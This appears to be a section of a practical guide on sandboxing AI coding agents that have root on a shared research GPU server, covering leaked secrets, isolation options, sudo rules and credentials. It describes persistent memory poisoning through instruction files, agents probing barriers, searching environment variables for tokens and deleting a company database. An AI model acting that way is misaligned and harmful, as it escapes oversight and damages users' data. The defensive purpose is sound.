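Older studies that filtered or tested their findings give lower shares. Dahlmanns and colleagues removed test keys from their results and found secrets, nearly all of them private keys, in 8.5% of 337,171 images. They collected part of that data in August 2022. GitGuardian's *Fresh from the Docks* covers almost 15 million images scanned in late 2024. About 3 million of them, or one in five, contained something that looked like a secret. GitGuardian tested 500,000 of the 1.2 million distinct secrets and found 100,000 that worked, in 170,000 images, or just over 1% of the total. The true share is probably higher because GitGuardian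 did not test the rest of the secrets and skipped many layers.

Of the secrets that worked, 97% were only in layers, so checking the image's configuration would have missed them. GitGuardian dates 60% of them to before 2024.

Pagani and Ivanov searched images layer by layer to recover files that later steps had deleted. Of 98,816 candidate credentials, they found that at least 199 worked, though they could test only some types. Of the 199, 81 gave access to OpenAI, Anthropic or Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. These are the keys a machine-learning group is most likely to have in a project folder. Morag found almost 4,000 AI keys in images uploaded during November 2025, but doesn't report how many images he scanned, so the rate is unknown.

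GitGuardian and the employers of Morag, Pagani and Ivanov all sell products that find such leaks, which gives them a reason to stress the problem. None of these studies separates images built by agents from those built by people. An agent could leak fewer secrets than a hurried student if it uses secret mounts, or more if it copies the whole project folder into the image.

Keeping images private only partly solves the problem. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that secrets in private Docker registries and privately run GitLab servers were three to four times more likely to be valid. The passage doesn't explain the difference, but people may well be less careful with a registry they think of as internal. On the laboratory's server, nine other people and all of their agents can read an image that contains a colleague's token.

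### Files that belong to root

A file created by a root process belongs to root. This also happens when the agent is root only inside an ordinary container and writes through a bind mount. A student may then find results in her own project folder that she can't edit. She can delete a root-owned file there, because deletion depends on her rights over the folder, but she can't delete a root-owned subfolder that has files in it, because she has no right to remove its contents.

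Root-owned directories in shared storage can cause problems for the next user. If the agent created `/data/runs/baseline` as root, a colleague's training script may run for six hours and then fail when it tries to save its first checkpoint there.

According to Docker's instructions for new users, someone who runs `docker` with sudo before joining the `docker` group may later get a "permission denied" error, because root now owns the settings folder in their home directory. The suggested fix is to change the owner of that folder and everything in it. This is safe for a private settings folder, but if an agent does the same to a shared project directory, it transfers ownership of every colleague's files to the user it is working for.

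The special shell that Docker describes for on-demand access causes a milder problem. Files created in it normally belong to the `docker` group, so colleagues in the project's own group may lose access to them.

Several settings prevent the problem. The student can start the container under her own user and group numbers, so that new files belong to her. In a rootless container, files created by the container's root user also belong to her on the host. With user ID remapping, they belong to a user number that no one on the machine has, which protects colleagues' files but leaves her with results she can't change.

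Many laboratories keep home directories on a separate server and reach them through NFS, the standard Unix system for sharing files over a network. By default, a Linux NFS server treats requests from root (user 0) as coming from an account with almost no rights, usually `nobody`. This is called root squashing. An agent with sudo can therefore fail to read a private folder that the student can open. If it mistakes this for a fault in the permissions, it may loosen them. Files that it creates as root in a folder anyone can write to will belong to `nobody`.

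Root squashing prevents some accidents, such as a clean-up run as root that accidentally reaches the home directories. But root can get around it, because in the common setup the file server accepts whatever user ID the client machine sends, and root on the client can run commands under any other user's ID. If an administrator switches root squashing off, root on one machine has full control over files that many other machines use.

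### Leftovers that change later results

Some leftovers do no visible damage but make research hard to repeat. Suppose the student's training script crashes inside the container, and the agent fixes it by editing one line of an installed library. The results look good, so she saves the container as a new image with `docker commit` and writes her paper. A reader who builds the environment from her recipe gets the original library, so the script either crashes or produces different numbers.

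The saved image preserves the edited library exactly, so she can repeat the run as long as she keeps the image. But the recipe doesn't show what the agent did, and nobody can make a slightly different version of the image, for instance for a new GPU that needs newer libraries. `docker commit` also doesn't save the contents of volumes and bind mounts.

Even a complete image can depend on a remote service, and it may behave differently if that service changes or closes. *Uncontained Danger* (2025) started containers from a collection of 200,000 Docker images, monitored their network traffic, and found that 13% of the images it evaluated had a remote dependency.

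A recipe can also give different results on different days, because it usually names its starting image by a tag, such as `python:3.12`. Kapelinski and colleagues describe a tag as a mutable label. The publisher can move it to a new image at any time, and so can anyone who has stolen the publisher's password. According to Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026), an intruder overwrote five existing tags of a code-checking tool with malicious images on 22 April 2026. A recipe that named the image by its digest, which is calculated from the image's contents, would still have used the old image.

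Even when the starting image is pinned, later build steps can install different versions of a library. A step that doesn't specify a version downloads the newest one available that day, but Docker on the laboratory's server may reuse last year's cached layer because the instruction hasn't changed. The student and a colleague at another university can then build the same recipe on the same afternoon and end up with different versions.

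An agent's changes to shared caches and environments also reach people who never used the agent. A group might share one Python environment on the data disk. If the agent upgrades a numerical library there to suit a student's script, a colleague comparing this week's run with last month's may think his new method caused a difference that came from the upgrade.

Leftover caches of processed data are harder to notice. Many training scripts process a dataset once, save the result and reuse it whenever a file with that name exists. Suppose the agent tests the script on the first 1,000 records and leaves the processed file in the shared cache. A colleague's next run then loads 1,000 records instead of two million. It finishes quickly without an error, and the only sign of the problem is a worse model.

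### Notes and settings that the agent loads again

An agent can also leave behind text that its next session loads. Claude Code reads an instruction file called `CLAUDE.md` when it starts, and many products save notes from earlier conversations. Anthropic warns that a growing share of an agent's context persists between sessions, including product memory, instruction files, mounted workspaces and the state directories of scheduled or long-running agents. If an attacker's instruction gets into any of these, the agent reloads it at every start. Anthropic calls this persistent memory poisoning and expects products to increasingly need classifiers that check what an agent loads at the start of a session.

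The same thing can happen without an attacker. An agent that cleared a full disk might write in its instruction file that "everything in `/data/tmp` is safe to delete". This was true on Thursday, when only the student used the directory. By the next month, a colleague has put his intermediate results there, and an agent in a new session has no reason to doubt the note. A classifier that looks for planted instructions would probably let the note through, because it reads like ordinary project advice. If the instruction file is in a shared code repository, colleagues' agents load it too.

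Project settings can have a more direct effect, because some of them make the harness run commands. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people reported three flaws to Anthropic that let a project run code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a newly copied project's settings at start-up and ran a command in them. Anthropic now delays this until the user has agreed to trust the folder. Members of a research group normally trust their group's repository, so a command that one member's agent added to the settings there will still run for the others.

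Deleting the container doesn't clear this state if the student mounted her home directory or project folder, where the files usually are. Anthropic's chat product claude.ai avoids the problem by running code in a container whose file system lasts for one session. The agent then has no lasting workspace, so it loses useful notes, such as one that says to leave the GPU driver alone, along with the bad ones. It's more practical for a research group to keep instruction files and project settings under version control and have a person review each change, as with code. The account holder also needs to occasionally read any private notes that a product stores elsewhere.

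### A clean-up that spares other people's work

Cleaning up is much easier if the student prepares for it before the agent starts.

1. List all containers (including stopped ones), images, volumes and networks. If the agent will have sudo, also list installed packages, scheduled jobs, services and authorised SSH keys. Keep the lists on another machine, because an agent with root could change them.
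2. Choose a label, such as `task=env-thursday`, and have the agent attach it to everything it creates in Docker. Docker accepts labels only when it creates an object. A small script that adds the label automatically is more reliable than an instruction to the model.
3. When the agent has finished, make the same lists again and compare them. New items without the label may belong to the agent or to a colleague who was working at the same time, so ask before deleting them.
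4. Write down what the agent changed as a recipe, with the starting image pinned by digest and the libraries by version. Build it without the cache and run a short test. Copy any results out of the volumes.
5. Stop the labelled containers and remove them, then remove the labelled images, volumes and networks. Containers come first because Docker won't delete a volume that one of them still uses.
6. Undo the changes to the host one at a time, give root-owned files back to their proper owners, and revoke any token the agent used in a build.

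The rebuild comes before the deletion because the rebuild may fail. If it does, the old container is the only evidence of what the agent did to make the script work.

Docker's prune commands can filter what they remove by label. `docker container prune --filter "label=task=env-thursday"` removes only stopped containers with that label. The matching command for volumes also needs `--all` to include named ones. The copy of Docker's manual that Debian distributes says the label filter covers containers, images, networks and volumes, but doesn't list build cache. Docker keeps a separate cache for each builder, however, so if the agent has its own builder, the student can clear that cache without slowing down anyone else's builds.

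The filter `label=keep` selects objects that have the label, and `label!=keep` selects all those that don't. Docker's own example uses the second form to spare volumes marked `keep`. This is sensible on a personal computer, but on the laboratory's server, where nine colleagues have never labelled anything, it selects all of their unused anonymous volumes.

An image also inherits the labels of the image it starts from, and a container inherits those of its image. If a colleague has built on the agent's image, his image and its containers also carry `task=env-thursday`, and the clean-up will delete any that are not in use. The student should therefore read the list of matching objects before confirming the deletion and should not let the agent skip the prompt with `-f`.

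A general prune with no label filter is unsafe on a shared daemon because it would also delete a colleague's stopped container. Adding an age filter such as `until=24h` doesn't help much, since it spares only what people created in the past day and would still delete a colleague's container that has been stopped for several days. A general prune is reasonable only when everything the daemon manages belongs to one person, such as when each user runs a separate rootless daemon.

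## Which kinds of isolation hold when the agent is root inside?

Giving each person a separate rootless daemon keeps their clean-ups separate and also changes what root inside a container can do to the host. An agent needs root to install system packages, but it can have root on the whole server, in one container or in a simulated computer.

What an agent with root inside a sandbox can do to the host depends on which host user that root account maps to, and on whether the agent's programs make system calls directly to the host's kernel. User namespaces can map root inside the sandbox to an unprivileged user on the host, while gVisor and virtual machines put another kernel between the agent's programs and the host's. None of them protects a folder that the student has mounted with write access for her agent to change.

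### How user numbers inside map to numbers outside

In ordinary Docker, a user number inside the container is the same number on the host. The other arrangements use a subordinate range, a block of user numbers that an administrator uses `/etc/subuid` to assign to an account. The line `student:100000:65536` assigns the `student` account 65,536 numbers, starting at 100000, that no user on the server has.

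Docker's *UID/GID mapping* gives the rules. If *s* is the first number in the range and *n* is the user number inside the container:

- with remapping by the daemon, *n* becomes *s* + *n*;
- in rootless mode, 0 becomes the person who started the daemon, and every other *n* becomes *s* + *n* − 1.

The student is user 1007. With a range that starts at 100000, the numbers work out as follows.

| User inside the container | Host user, ordinary Docker | Host user, remapped Docker | Host user, rootless |
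|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 0 (root) | 100000 | 1007 (the student) |
| 1 | 1 | 100001 | 100000 |
| 1000 | 1000 | 101000 | 100999 |

Rootless numbers are one lower because root inside uses the student's own number, which leaves the first spare number for user 1.

Now suppose the container mounts the shared directory `/data/runs`, where everyone may add files but may delete only their own, as in `/tmp`. The directory holds a colleague's saved model, which only he may change, and a results file that only the student may change.

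| Action inside the container | Ordinary Docker | Remapped Docker | Rootless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root overwrites the colleague's model | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Root overwrites the student's results | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| Root creates a file | it belongs to root | it belongs to 100000 | it belongs to the student |
| User 1000 creates a file | it belongs to host user 1000 | it belongs to 101000 | it belongs to 100999 |

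Rootless mode suits the student best. With remapping, the agent can't update her results until somebody loosens their permissions.

The case in the last row causes trouble in all three arrangements. In ordinary Docker, the file belongs to whichever colleague is user 1000. In rootless mode it belongs to user 100999, so the student can't delete it from her normal shell. She has to open a shell with the same mapping as the container, which she can do in Podman with `podman unshare`.

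The mapping can also mislead an agent. SUSE's *Running Podman in Rootless Mode* shows that a user's own files appear to belong to root inside a rootless container. Files whose owners have no user number in the container appear to belong to `nobody`. An agent might take root's ownership of the student's results for a fault and transfer them to user 1000 inside the container. On the host they would then belong to user 100999, and she would lose access to them. Podman's option `--userns=keep-id` prevents the confusion by giving her the same user number inside and outside, but the agent then doesn't start as root.

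### Containers that use the host's kernel

**Ordinary Docker** provides the least protection in this group, because root inside the container is still user 0 on the host. But nearly all software works in it, and the student can use every GPU feature that the host's driver supports.

**Docker with remapped users** needs one setting in the daemon's configuration. Root inside the container can still change files that everyone may write to. It can also change files that root in other containers created in a shared directory, because the daemon uses the same mapping for every container and so all of these files belong to user 100000.

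Turning remapping on hides everyone's existing images and containers until the administrator turns it off again, because Docker switches to a new storage directory. Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* therefore recommends enabling it on a new installation. Remapped containers also can't share the host's network or process list, and a privileged container needs an exemption from remapping.

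**Rootless Docker and Podman** remove the root daemon. Docker's *Rootless mode* runs both the daemon and its containers inside a user namespace, and Podman has no central daemon. With either, the student's agent can't load a kernel module, stop a colleague's run or restart the server's services.

This protection depends on removing her account from the `docker` group. *Rootless vs Rootfull*, from epics-containers, a project that packages control software for particle accelerators, describes running both kinds of Docker on one machine and switching between them with an environment variable. If her account can still use the standard daemon, the agent can get root on the host by changing that setting. The same project reports that the Diamond Light Source, a British research facility, uses rootless containers because its users have no root privileges.

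Rootless mode has several costs:

- Network traffic is usually slower, because it passes through an ordinary program instead of the kernel. Since version 29.5, Docker has offered the host's network as a faster alternative, at the price of less isolation.
- Docker doesn't support AppArmor in this mode. On older systems that use the first version of control groups, it also ignores limits on memory and processor time, so an agent could use far more than the student intended.
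- Users can't easily share images, according to Podman. If all ten people need the same 15 GB image, they may store 150 GB instead of 15.

**Apptainer**, formerly Singularity, is common on research clusters. It normally runs a container as the user who started it. Apptainer's *User Namespaces & Fakeroot* explains that the default installation no longer includes a component with root privileges. With the `--fakeroot` option, the user appears as root inside the container and can install packages.

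Apptainer protects the host system from its users, but does much less to protect a user from an agent running in the container. *Security in SingularityCE*, Sylabs' document about a closely related program, states the design principle as "Favor integration over isolation". SingularityCE containers can easily use GPUs and network file systems, and they share the host's network and process list by default. Apptainer also mounts the user's home directory by default, so an agent in the container could delete a thesis stored there as easily as an agent running outside a container.

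### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox restricts a program directly, without an image or a daemon. Bubblewrap and Landlock both work without root. Bubblewrap, which Codex and Claude Code use on Linux, gives a command its own view of the filesystem. Landlock is a kernel feature that lets a process give up access to files and network ports for itself and every process it starts.

These sandboxes also stop sudo from raising a command's privileges, even if the student has a NOPASSWD rule. Bubblewrap can make her appear as root inside the sandbox, but many package installations fail because only one user ID is available there. A process sandbox is therefore better suited to editing and testing code than to building an environment.

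*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock with a filter on system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. The kernel enforces rules known in advance, such as which folders a command may write to. A supervising process handles decisions that depend on what happens during the run, such as which address a program tries to contact. Sandlock can also hold a command's file changes until someone accepts or discards them. For a clean-up script, this would let the student see the deletions before they reach her project.

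Start-up time matters because agents run many short commands. The paper's comparison gives about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 30 for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker (a small virtual machine), 200 for gVisor and 300 for rootless Docker. If an agent ran 500 commands and started a new sandbox for each, start-up would take 3 seconds in total with Sandlock and two and a half minutes with rootless Docker. The difference nearly disappears if the agent keeps one container open for the whole session.

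Sandlock passed all ten of its designers' tests, which included blocking reads, writes and connections, but this is a small set, run on one workstation with no GPU work. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and does not fall back to weaker protection on older kernels. Wang and Zheng consider its memory and process limits adequate against accidental overuse but not against deliberate attacks, and they treat kernel flaws as out of scope. For hostile users who share a machine, they recommend a small virtual machine.

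### What one kernel flaw can undo

With all of the options so far, the agent's programs still make system calls to the host's kernel. The kernel enforces the separation between containers, so a flaw in it can remove that separation for every container on the server at once. gVisor, an open-source project that builds an alternative, describes a program that makes such calls as "only one system call away from host compromise".

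User namespaces remove the need for a root daemon, but they also let ordinary users reach parts of the kernel that previously only root could use. The Apptainer project acknowledges that many kernel exploits have started from unprivileged user namespaces, in recent years almost always combined with network namespaces. It recommends allowing unprivileged user namespaces but disabling network namespaces where possible. Docker and Podman then have to share the host's network. According to Sylabs, many computing centres disable unprivileged user namespaces altogether.

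The programs that start containers can have flaws too. Docker starts them with runc, and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives them access to GPUs. Both do part of their work as root in a standard installation.

| Date | Component | Possible effect | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | runc | a container could reach the host's files | 1.1.12 |
| September 2024 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | a container could reach the host's files | 1.16.2 |
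| July 2025 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | a container could run code with higher privileges | 1.17.8 |
| November 2025 | runc | a container could gain control of the host | 1.2.8 and 1.3.3 |

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* recommend the September 2024 update to all users. On a small laboratory server, such updates depend on a part-time administrator who also has to avoid interrupting everyone's runs.

For accidents, these kernel flaws matter less than the user ID mapping and the mounts, because an agent that misjudges a path can delete whatever its user ID allows without exploiting one. But a capable agent may look for a way around a barrier, as some of Anthropic's models have done, and the group may have it run code that nobody has checked. A second kernel is more useful in those cases.

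### gVisor and virtual machines

gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the agent's programs and the host. Its main component, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and handles each system call itself. If the agent lists the running processes, the Sentry answers from its own list, which contains only processes in the sandbox. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that even a privileged user inside can change only virtual versions of resources such as the system time and kernel settings.

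The Sentry makes only a restricted set of calls to the host, and it never passes on the program's system calls unchanged. To break out, a program would have to exploit flaws in both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code.

gVisor's main drawback is compatibility. Its developers have to rewrite each Linux feature for the Sentry, so software that depends on a missing feature fails. Programs that make many system calls can also run more slowly. An administrator can add gVisor to Docker as an alternative to runc, but someone with access to the Docker daemon still has to start the container. The agent should not have that access, because it could use it to start another container without gVisor.

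A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which root inside can replace without stopping the host. MicroVMs are small virtual machines that leave out most of the simulated hardware so that they start quickly. Kata Containers, for example, runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines.

The gVisor project, which offers a competing approach, calls virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation. A virtual machine needs a second kernel, which has to be started and updated, and memory that the host usually has to set aside in advance. The hypervisor and the simulated devices can also have flaws, and the gVisor project argues that using virtualisation hardware doesn't by itself make a system safer. That argument favours its own approach, but the point about simulated devices is sound. A virtual machine with few devices and one shared folder exposes less of the host than one with many of both.

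### GPUs add a driver to what the group must trust

Containers use the host's GPU driver, so the group has to trust that driver and the container toolkit as well as Linux. An agent that triggers a driver fault can also stop other people's GPU jobs, whatever user ID it runs under.

gVisor reduces this risk only partly. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that a component called nvproxy passes requests from the sandbox to the host's driver. It forwards only the kinds of request that it supports, which blocks flaws in unsupported features, but a flaw in a supported feature stays reachable. The protection against flaws elsewhere in Linux remains.

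The component has to match the exact driver version, because NVIDIA may change the format of these requests between releases. If the laboratory upgrades its driver before gVisor supports the new version, GPU work in the sandbox stops. Google Cloud's documentation for *GKE Sandbox*, a hosted service that uses gVisor, warns against letting sandboxes take turns on one GPU, because the GPU doesn't fully isolate them.

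Passthrough gives a virtual machine a whole GPU. NVIDIA warns that the virtual machine can't use a GPU while the host's driver controls it. A GPU reserved for the student's virtual machine is therefore unavailable to everyone's containers, even when the GPU is idle.

Before using passthrough, an administrator may also have to change the server's firmware settings, which requires a reboot. Automated tools can reserve more GPUs for virtual machines than the group intended. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes a Kata setup in which one component prepares all GPUs on the machine for virtual machines. On the laboratory's server, that would make all eight unavailable to ordinary containers.

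Some GPUs can be split among several virtual machines. The method in Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines* requires a supported recent card, such as an L4 or L40, and a driver that NVIDIA provides only through its enterprise portal. A small research group may have neither. Google's service doesn't support GPUs in its microVMs, so a group can't assume that a small virtual machine will run its training jobs.

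### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of three products, depending on how well users can supervise the agent (*How we contain Claude across products*).

The chat product claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The agent can't access the user's computer, so very little can go wrong there, but it also can't edit the user's files in place. The closest equivalent for the laboratory would be a separate machine to which the student uploads a copy of her project.

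Claude Code runs on the user's machine, in a process sandbox. By default, sandboxed commands can read files and write inside the workspace, but can't use the network. A more privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. According to Anthropic, a persuasive planted instruction or a careless approval can therefore let a command run unsandboxed. Anthropic accepts this risk partly because developers can usually read and judge shell commands.

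Claude Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to judge such commands. It uses a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user has chosen and Claude's own settings folder. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine as an ordinary Linux user, and no process outside could grant it an exception. But the product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop to the host and kept running code in the virtual machine. Anthropic says this change had little effect on security.

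Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Two work outside the guest's kernel and would still hold if the agent became root. Anthropic names the hypervisor and vsock, a communication channel between guest and host, as the boundary around the mounted workspace. The other four mechanisms depend on the guest's kernel, which root can change, so Anthropic keeps them minimal.

For any setup, the laboratory can check whether an agent with root access could remove each limit. An agent that is root in a virtual machine can switch off a firewall or remove a disk limit set inside that machine. Limits enforced by the host stay in force, such as read-only access to the dataset or a fixed amount of memory.

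Anthropic also found that established components such as gVisor, the system-call filter and the hypervisor held up, while a network filter it had built itself failed. This is a reason to use a maintained tool, if one would do the job, rather than write a sandbox script for the laboratory.

### Obstacles on research machines

Rootless containers often can't store their images in home directories on a network file system. Unpacking an image creates files under several subordinate user IDs, and the file server rejects them because it has no record of the user namespace. Rocky Linux's *Rootless Podman* warns of the same problem on GPFS and Lustre, two file systems common on clusters. The images have to go on a local disk, but network datasets can still be mounted.

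Local storage ties a container to one machine. To avoid this, Brown's computer science department gives each user a disk image to store their containers. The image is backed up and mounts automatically when the user logs in to a department machine, but it can be mounted on only one machine at a time.

The user-number ranges also must not overlap, or two people's containers could change each other's files. According to Apptainer, if the student graduates and the administrator gives her range to someone else, the new user can open any files left under the old numbers. Machines that share a data disk also need the same ranges, but Apptainer's command changes them only on the machine where it runs.

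An account without a range can still run some containers. Red Hat, which develops Podman, describes a tiny test image that worked because all its files belonged to root. A Fedora Linux image failed because it contained a mail directory belonging to group 12, which didn't exist inside the namespace. Podman has a setting for clusters that ignores such errors and assigns every file to the one available user, but programs that later try to switch to another user still fail.

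Rocky Linux lists `podman system reset --force` as a last resort for these mapping errors and warns that it deletes all the user's containers, images and volumes. An agent that finds this command in a search may run it to clear the error without realizing what it deletes. A rootless setup at least limits the loss to the student's own containers.

Rootless containers can also break access through project groups. The student's groups may appear as `nobody` inside the container, and Rocky Linux suggests adding each group by number. This makes the group list look right, but group numbers inside the container are mapped to different ones on the host. If the range starts at 100000, group 2001 inside is normally group 102000 on the host, which has no access to the project's files. Podman's option to keep the user's existing groups preserves access, even though the group names look wrong. Opening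 a project file is therefore a better test than reading the list of groups.

Building images is often harder than running them, since package installers expect to create files owned by several users. *Building without elevated privileges with --fakeroot*, a guide to Singularity, notes that many computer centres don't allow `--fakeroot`. Users there can usually build the image elsewhere and copy it to the cluster. The student could build hers with rootless Podman on the laboratory's server and run it with Apptainer on the university's cluster, where her agent doesn't need to be root.

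### Matching isolation to the task

The table assumes that the agent cannot reach a root daemon and that the student mounts only what the task needs.

| Task | Suitable isolation | What remains at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Edit and test code with installed tools | process sandbox | files in the writable workspace |
| Install system packages or build an environment | rootless Docker or Podman | mounted files that the student may change |
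| Train on the laboratory's GPUs | rootless container with selected GPUs | mounted files, and other GPU jobs if the driver fails |
| Run a finished environment on a cluster | Apptainer, without the home directory where possible | the user's files and jobs |
| Run unchecked code without a GPU | gVisor or a small virtual machine | whatever the host shares with it |
| Run unchecked code on a GPU | virtual machine with its own GPU; gVisor if that isn't available | shared folders; with gVisor, also the host's GPU driver |
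| Test a new kernel or GPU driver | full virtual machine with its own GPU | the virtual machine's contents and shared folders |
| Upgrade the server's own GPU driver | none, because the change has to happen on the host | everyone's GPU jobs |

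## How can an agent get only the access its task needs?

Even strong isolation doesn't protect what the student chooses to share with the agent. If she shares her project folder with write access and supplies a GitHub token that can delete repositories, the agent can delete both the project and its copy on GitHub. She grants access to each folder, token, device and network address separately, and can usually make that access narrower than the default.

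Limiting an agent's access also lets people use it in more places. Anthropic notes that people can deploy an agent far more broadly if it can only read a database than if it can change live data.

### Narrow sudo rules and their limits

A sudo rule can specify the user, the machine, the account under which a command runs and the command itself. The administrator could write this one for the student:

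```
student gpuserver = (root) NOTAFTER=20261009180000Z TIMEOUT=10m NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/systemctl restart student-notebook.service
```

It lets her, and therefore her agent, restart her own notebook server as root without a password. The rule expires at 18:00 UTC on 9 October 2026, and sudo stops the command if it takes longer than ten minutes.

Without the last two words, the rule would cover `systemctl` with any arguments, including a reboot. Wildcards can also make a rule much broader than it looks. Suppose the administrator lets the student take ownership of files in her results directory with the rule `/usr/bin/chown student /data/runs/student/*`. According to the sudo manual that Arch Linux publishes, a `*` in a command's arguments also matches spaces and slashes, so the rule would allow a command that includes a second path, in a colleague's directory. An agent could easily write such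 a command while trying to fix two permission errors at once.

Sudo 1.9.10 and later also accept regular expressions, which describe the permitted text more precisely. But sudo still compares only the text. If the results directory contains a symbolic link to a colleague's file, `chown` normally follows the link and changes that file's owner.

For some programs, careful arguments don't help much, because running other code or changing files is their purpose:

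- A package manager runs the installation scripts inside packages as root, so permission to install any package is permission to run any script.
- A text editor running as root can change every file on the local disks, including sudo's own rules, and many editors can start a shell.
- An interpreter such as Python runs whatever program the user gives it.

Permission to run any of these as root usually amounts to full root access. Many less obvious programs can also start a shell, including those that display long text one page at a time. The sudo manual says that restricting users to programs that can't start a shell is "often unworkable".

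Sudo's NOEXEC tag prevents a program from starting other programs, while INTERCEPT allows only those that the sudo rules permit. Neither prevents a root program from overwriting files. For configuration files, `sudoedit` is safer, because the editor runs with the student's own permissions on a temporary copy and sudo then updates the original. The administrator still has to choose the files carefully, because anyone who can edit the settings of a service that runs as root can probably make that service run something else.

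### Alternatives to sudo

The student's agent would most often use sudo to install system packages. The simplest alternative is to ask the administrator to install them. This suits rare changes that affect everyone, such as a new GPU driver, because the administrator can warn the group and choose a quiet time. If the request comes on a weekend, the agent may have to wait until Monday.

If the same request comes up every week, the group can write a small service that performs one privileged operation. The service runs as root, separately from the agent, and accepts nothing except the name of a package:

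1. The agent sends a name, for instance `libsndfile1`, a library for reading audio files.
2. The service gets the sender's user number from the kernel and looks up the package on a list that the group has approved.
3. It runs the package manager in simulation mode and refuses if the plan would upgrade or remove anything already on the server.
4. It installs the package from the distribution's own repository and records the request.

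The third step would prevent an accidental driver upgrade. A mistake in the service could affect all ten people, so someone other than its author should review the code, and only root should be able to change it. The service should also be very short, because home-made components can fail, as Anthropic's network filter did. Even when the service works perfectly, it installs every package for the whole group.

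The third option is to let the agent be root inside a rootless container. This suits the audio library, which the student needs only in her own environment, and the group doesn't have to maintain a list of packages.

### Working copies, read-only data and links

An agent that works on a copy can't destroy the original by mistake, as long as it can't access the original. A Git clone works well for code because it has its own history. A Git worktree gives less protection because it is a second folder that shares the original's history, so an agent that damages the history damages it for both folders.

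Starting the agent inside the copy doesn't confine it there. Aalto University warns that selecting a project directory doesn't necessarily block access to the home directory, where people keep API keys and SSH settings. The sandbox or container must exclude the home directory.

The student should mount large datasets read-only instead of copying them. She has to request read-only access because bind mounts are writable by default, according to Docker's *Bind mounts*. Even then, a disk mounted inside the directory may stay writable. If `/data` contains a second disk at `/data/archive`, Docker can make that disk read-only too only on Linux 5.12 or later. On an older kernel, `/data/archive` stays writable even if she mounts `/data` read-only.

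Anthropic's Claude Cowork has a mode between these two, in which the agent can read and write files but not delete them. Ordinary Linux bind mounts have no such mode. On common Linux file systems, an administrator can get a similar effect by running `chattr +a` on a directory, which lets users add files to it but not delete or rename them. This breaks programs that save a checkpoint under a temporary name and then rename it. It also doesn't protect a file's contents, since an agent that is allowed to write to a file can empty it.

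Software that checks paths has to account for links, which can lead outside a permitted folder. Suppose the harness allows writing only in `/home/student/project`, and that folder contains a link called `data` that leads to `/data/runs`. The path `/home/student/project/data/model.pt` begins with the permitted folder, so a check of the text alone accepts it, and the agent overwrites a shared file. Anthropic therefore recommends resolving links before validating a path. The harness would then check `/data/runs/model.pt` and refuse the write. A container that doesn't mount `/data/runs` also prevents the overwrite, because the shared folder isn't accessible inside it.

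### Credentials

An agent running under the student's account can use her SSH keys and saved tokens. The administrator can instead give the agent its own account, `student-agent`, that has none of them. Colleagues can then see which processes on the server belong to her agent.

Anthropic considers it an open question whether agents in general should have their own identity or inherit the user's permissions. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, outside the virtual machine. The virtual machine gets a token with limited rights for one session, and revoking it doesn't affect the user's credentials. Being able to revoke access separately is a strong argument for giving agents their own accounts on a shared server, since the administrator can cut off a misbehaving agent while the user keeps working.

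If the agent needs a token, the student can limit what the token permits, which project it covers and how long it lasts. A token that can only read one private model and expires on Friday is much safer than her usual one. The expiry date matters less than the other two limits, because an agent can delete something in a second. The agent that reportedly deleted a company's database did so with a single request, which would have failed if its token had lacked deletion rights.

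Often the student doesn't need to give the agent the token. She can download the private model herself and mount it read-only. For Git, Aalto recommends that the agent suggest commands and the user run them in a separate terminal, so the agent never has the credentials.

The harness needs a key to contact the model. Aalto suggests keeping such keys in environment variables or a secret store. An environment variable is less secure if the agent's commands can read it, and agents have searched environment variables for tokens before. A proxy, a program that passes requests on, can run outside the container and add the key to each request. This prevents the agent from copying the key, but the agent can still run up a bill by using it.

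Keeping credentials away from the agent also protects against malicious instructions that the user passes on unknowingly. In Anthropic's internal security exercise, an employee pasted in a malicious prompt that asked for the contents of a credentials file. Because the prompt came from the employee, the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack.

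### Memory, processors, disk and time

By default, a container can use as much of the server's memory and processor time as the kernel will give it, according to Docker's *Resource constraints*. If memory runs out, the kernel may kill any process to free some. It tends to choose large ones, so a colleague's training run could die because the student's agent loaded a dataset twice. If the agent's container has a memory limit, the kernel kills a process inside that container instead.

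If the student sets `--memory` to 64 GB and leaves the swap setting alone, the container can use another 64 GB of swap, which is disk space used as extra memory. Setting `--memory-swap` to 64 GB as well prevents this. `--cpus` caps the processor time the container can use, while `--cpu-shares` only sets its priority when the processors are busy. A limit on the number of processes stops a faulty loop from starting thousands of them.

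These limits work in rootless containers only if the server uses systemd and the second version of control groups. Even then, according to Docker, ordinary users can typically limit only memory and the number of processes, unless the administrator also lets them limit processor time and disk traffic. On the older version, rootless Podman ignores memory and processor limits, as rootless Docker does, and gives no error message, according to GitLab's *Docs*, a proposed addition to the company's instructions for automated jobs.

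An ordinary disk quota counts files by owner, but a rootless container spreads its files over many user IDs, so the quota misses some of them. Giving the agent's account its own fixed-size file system works better, because filling it doesn't fill the system disk.

GPUs are harder to divide, and the memory limit above doesn't cover GPU memory. The simplest approach is to give the container only one whole GPU. yhren's *Docker unlimited resources* shows that Podman can do this once an administrator has generated a list of the server's GPUs. Setting the environment variable `CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES` doesn't enforce this limit, because it only selects which GPUs programs use, and an agent can change it.

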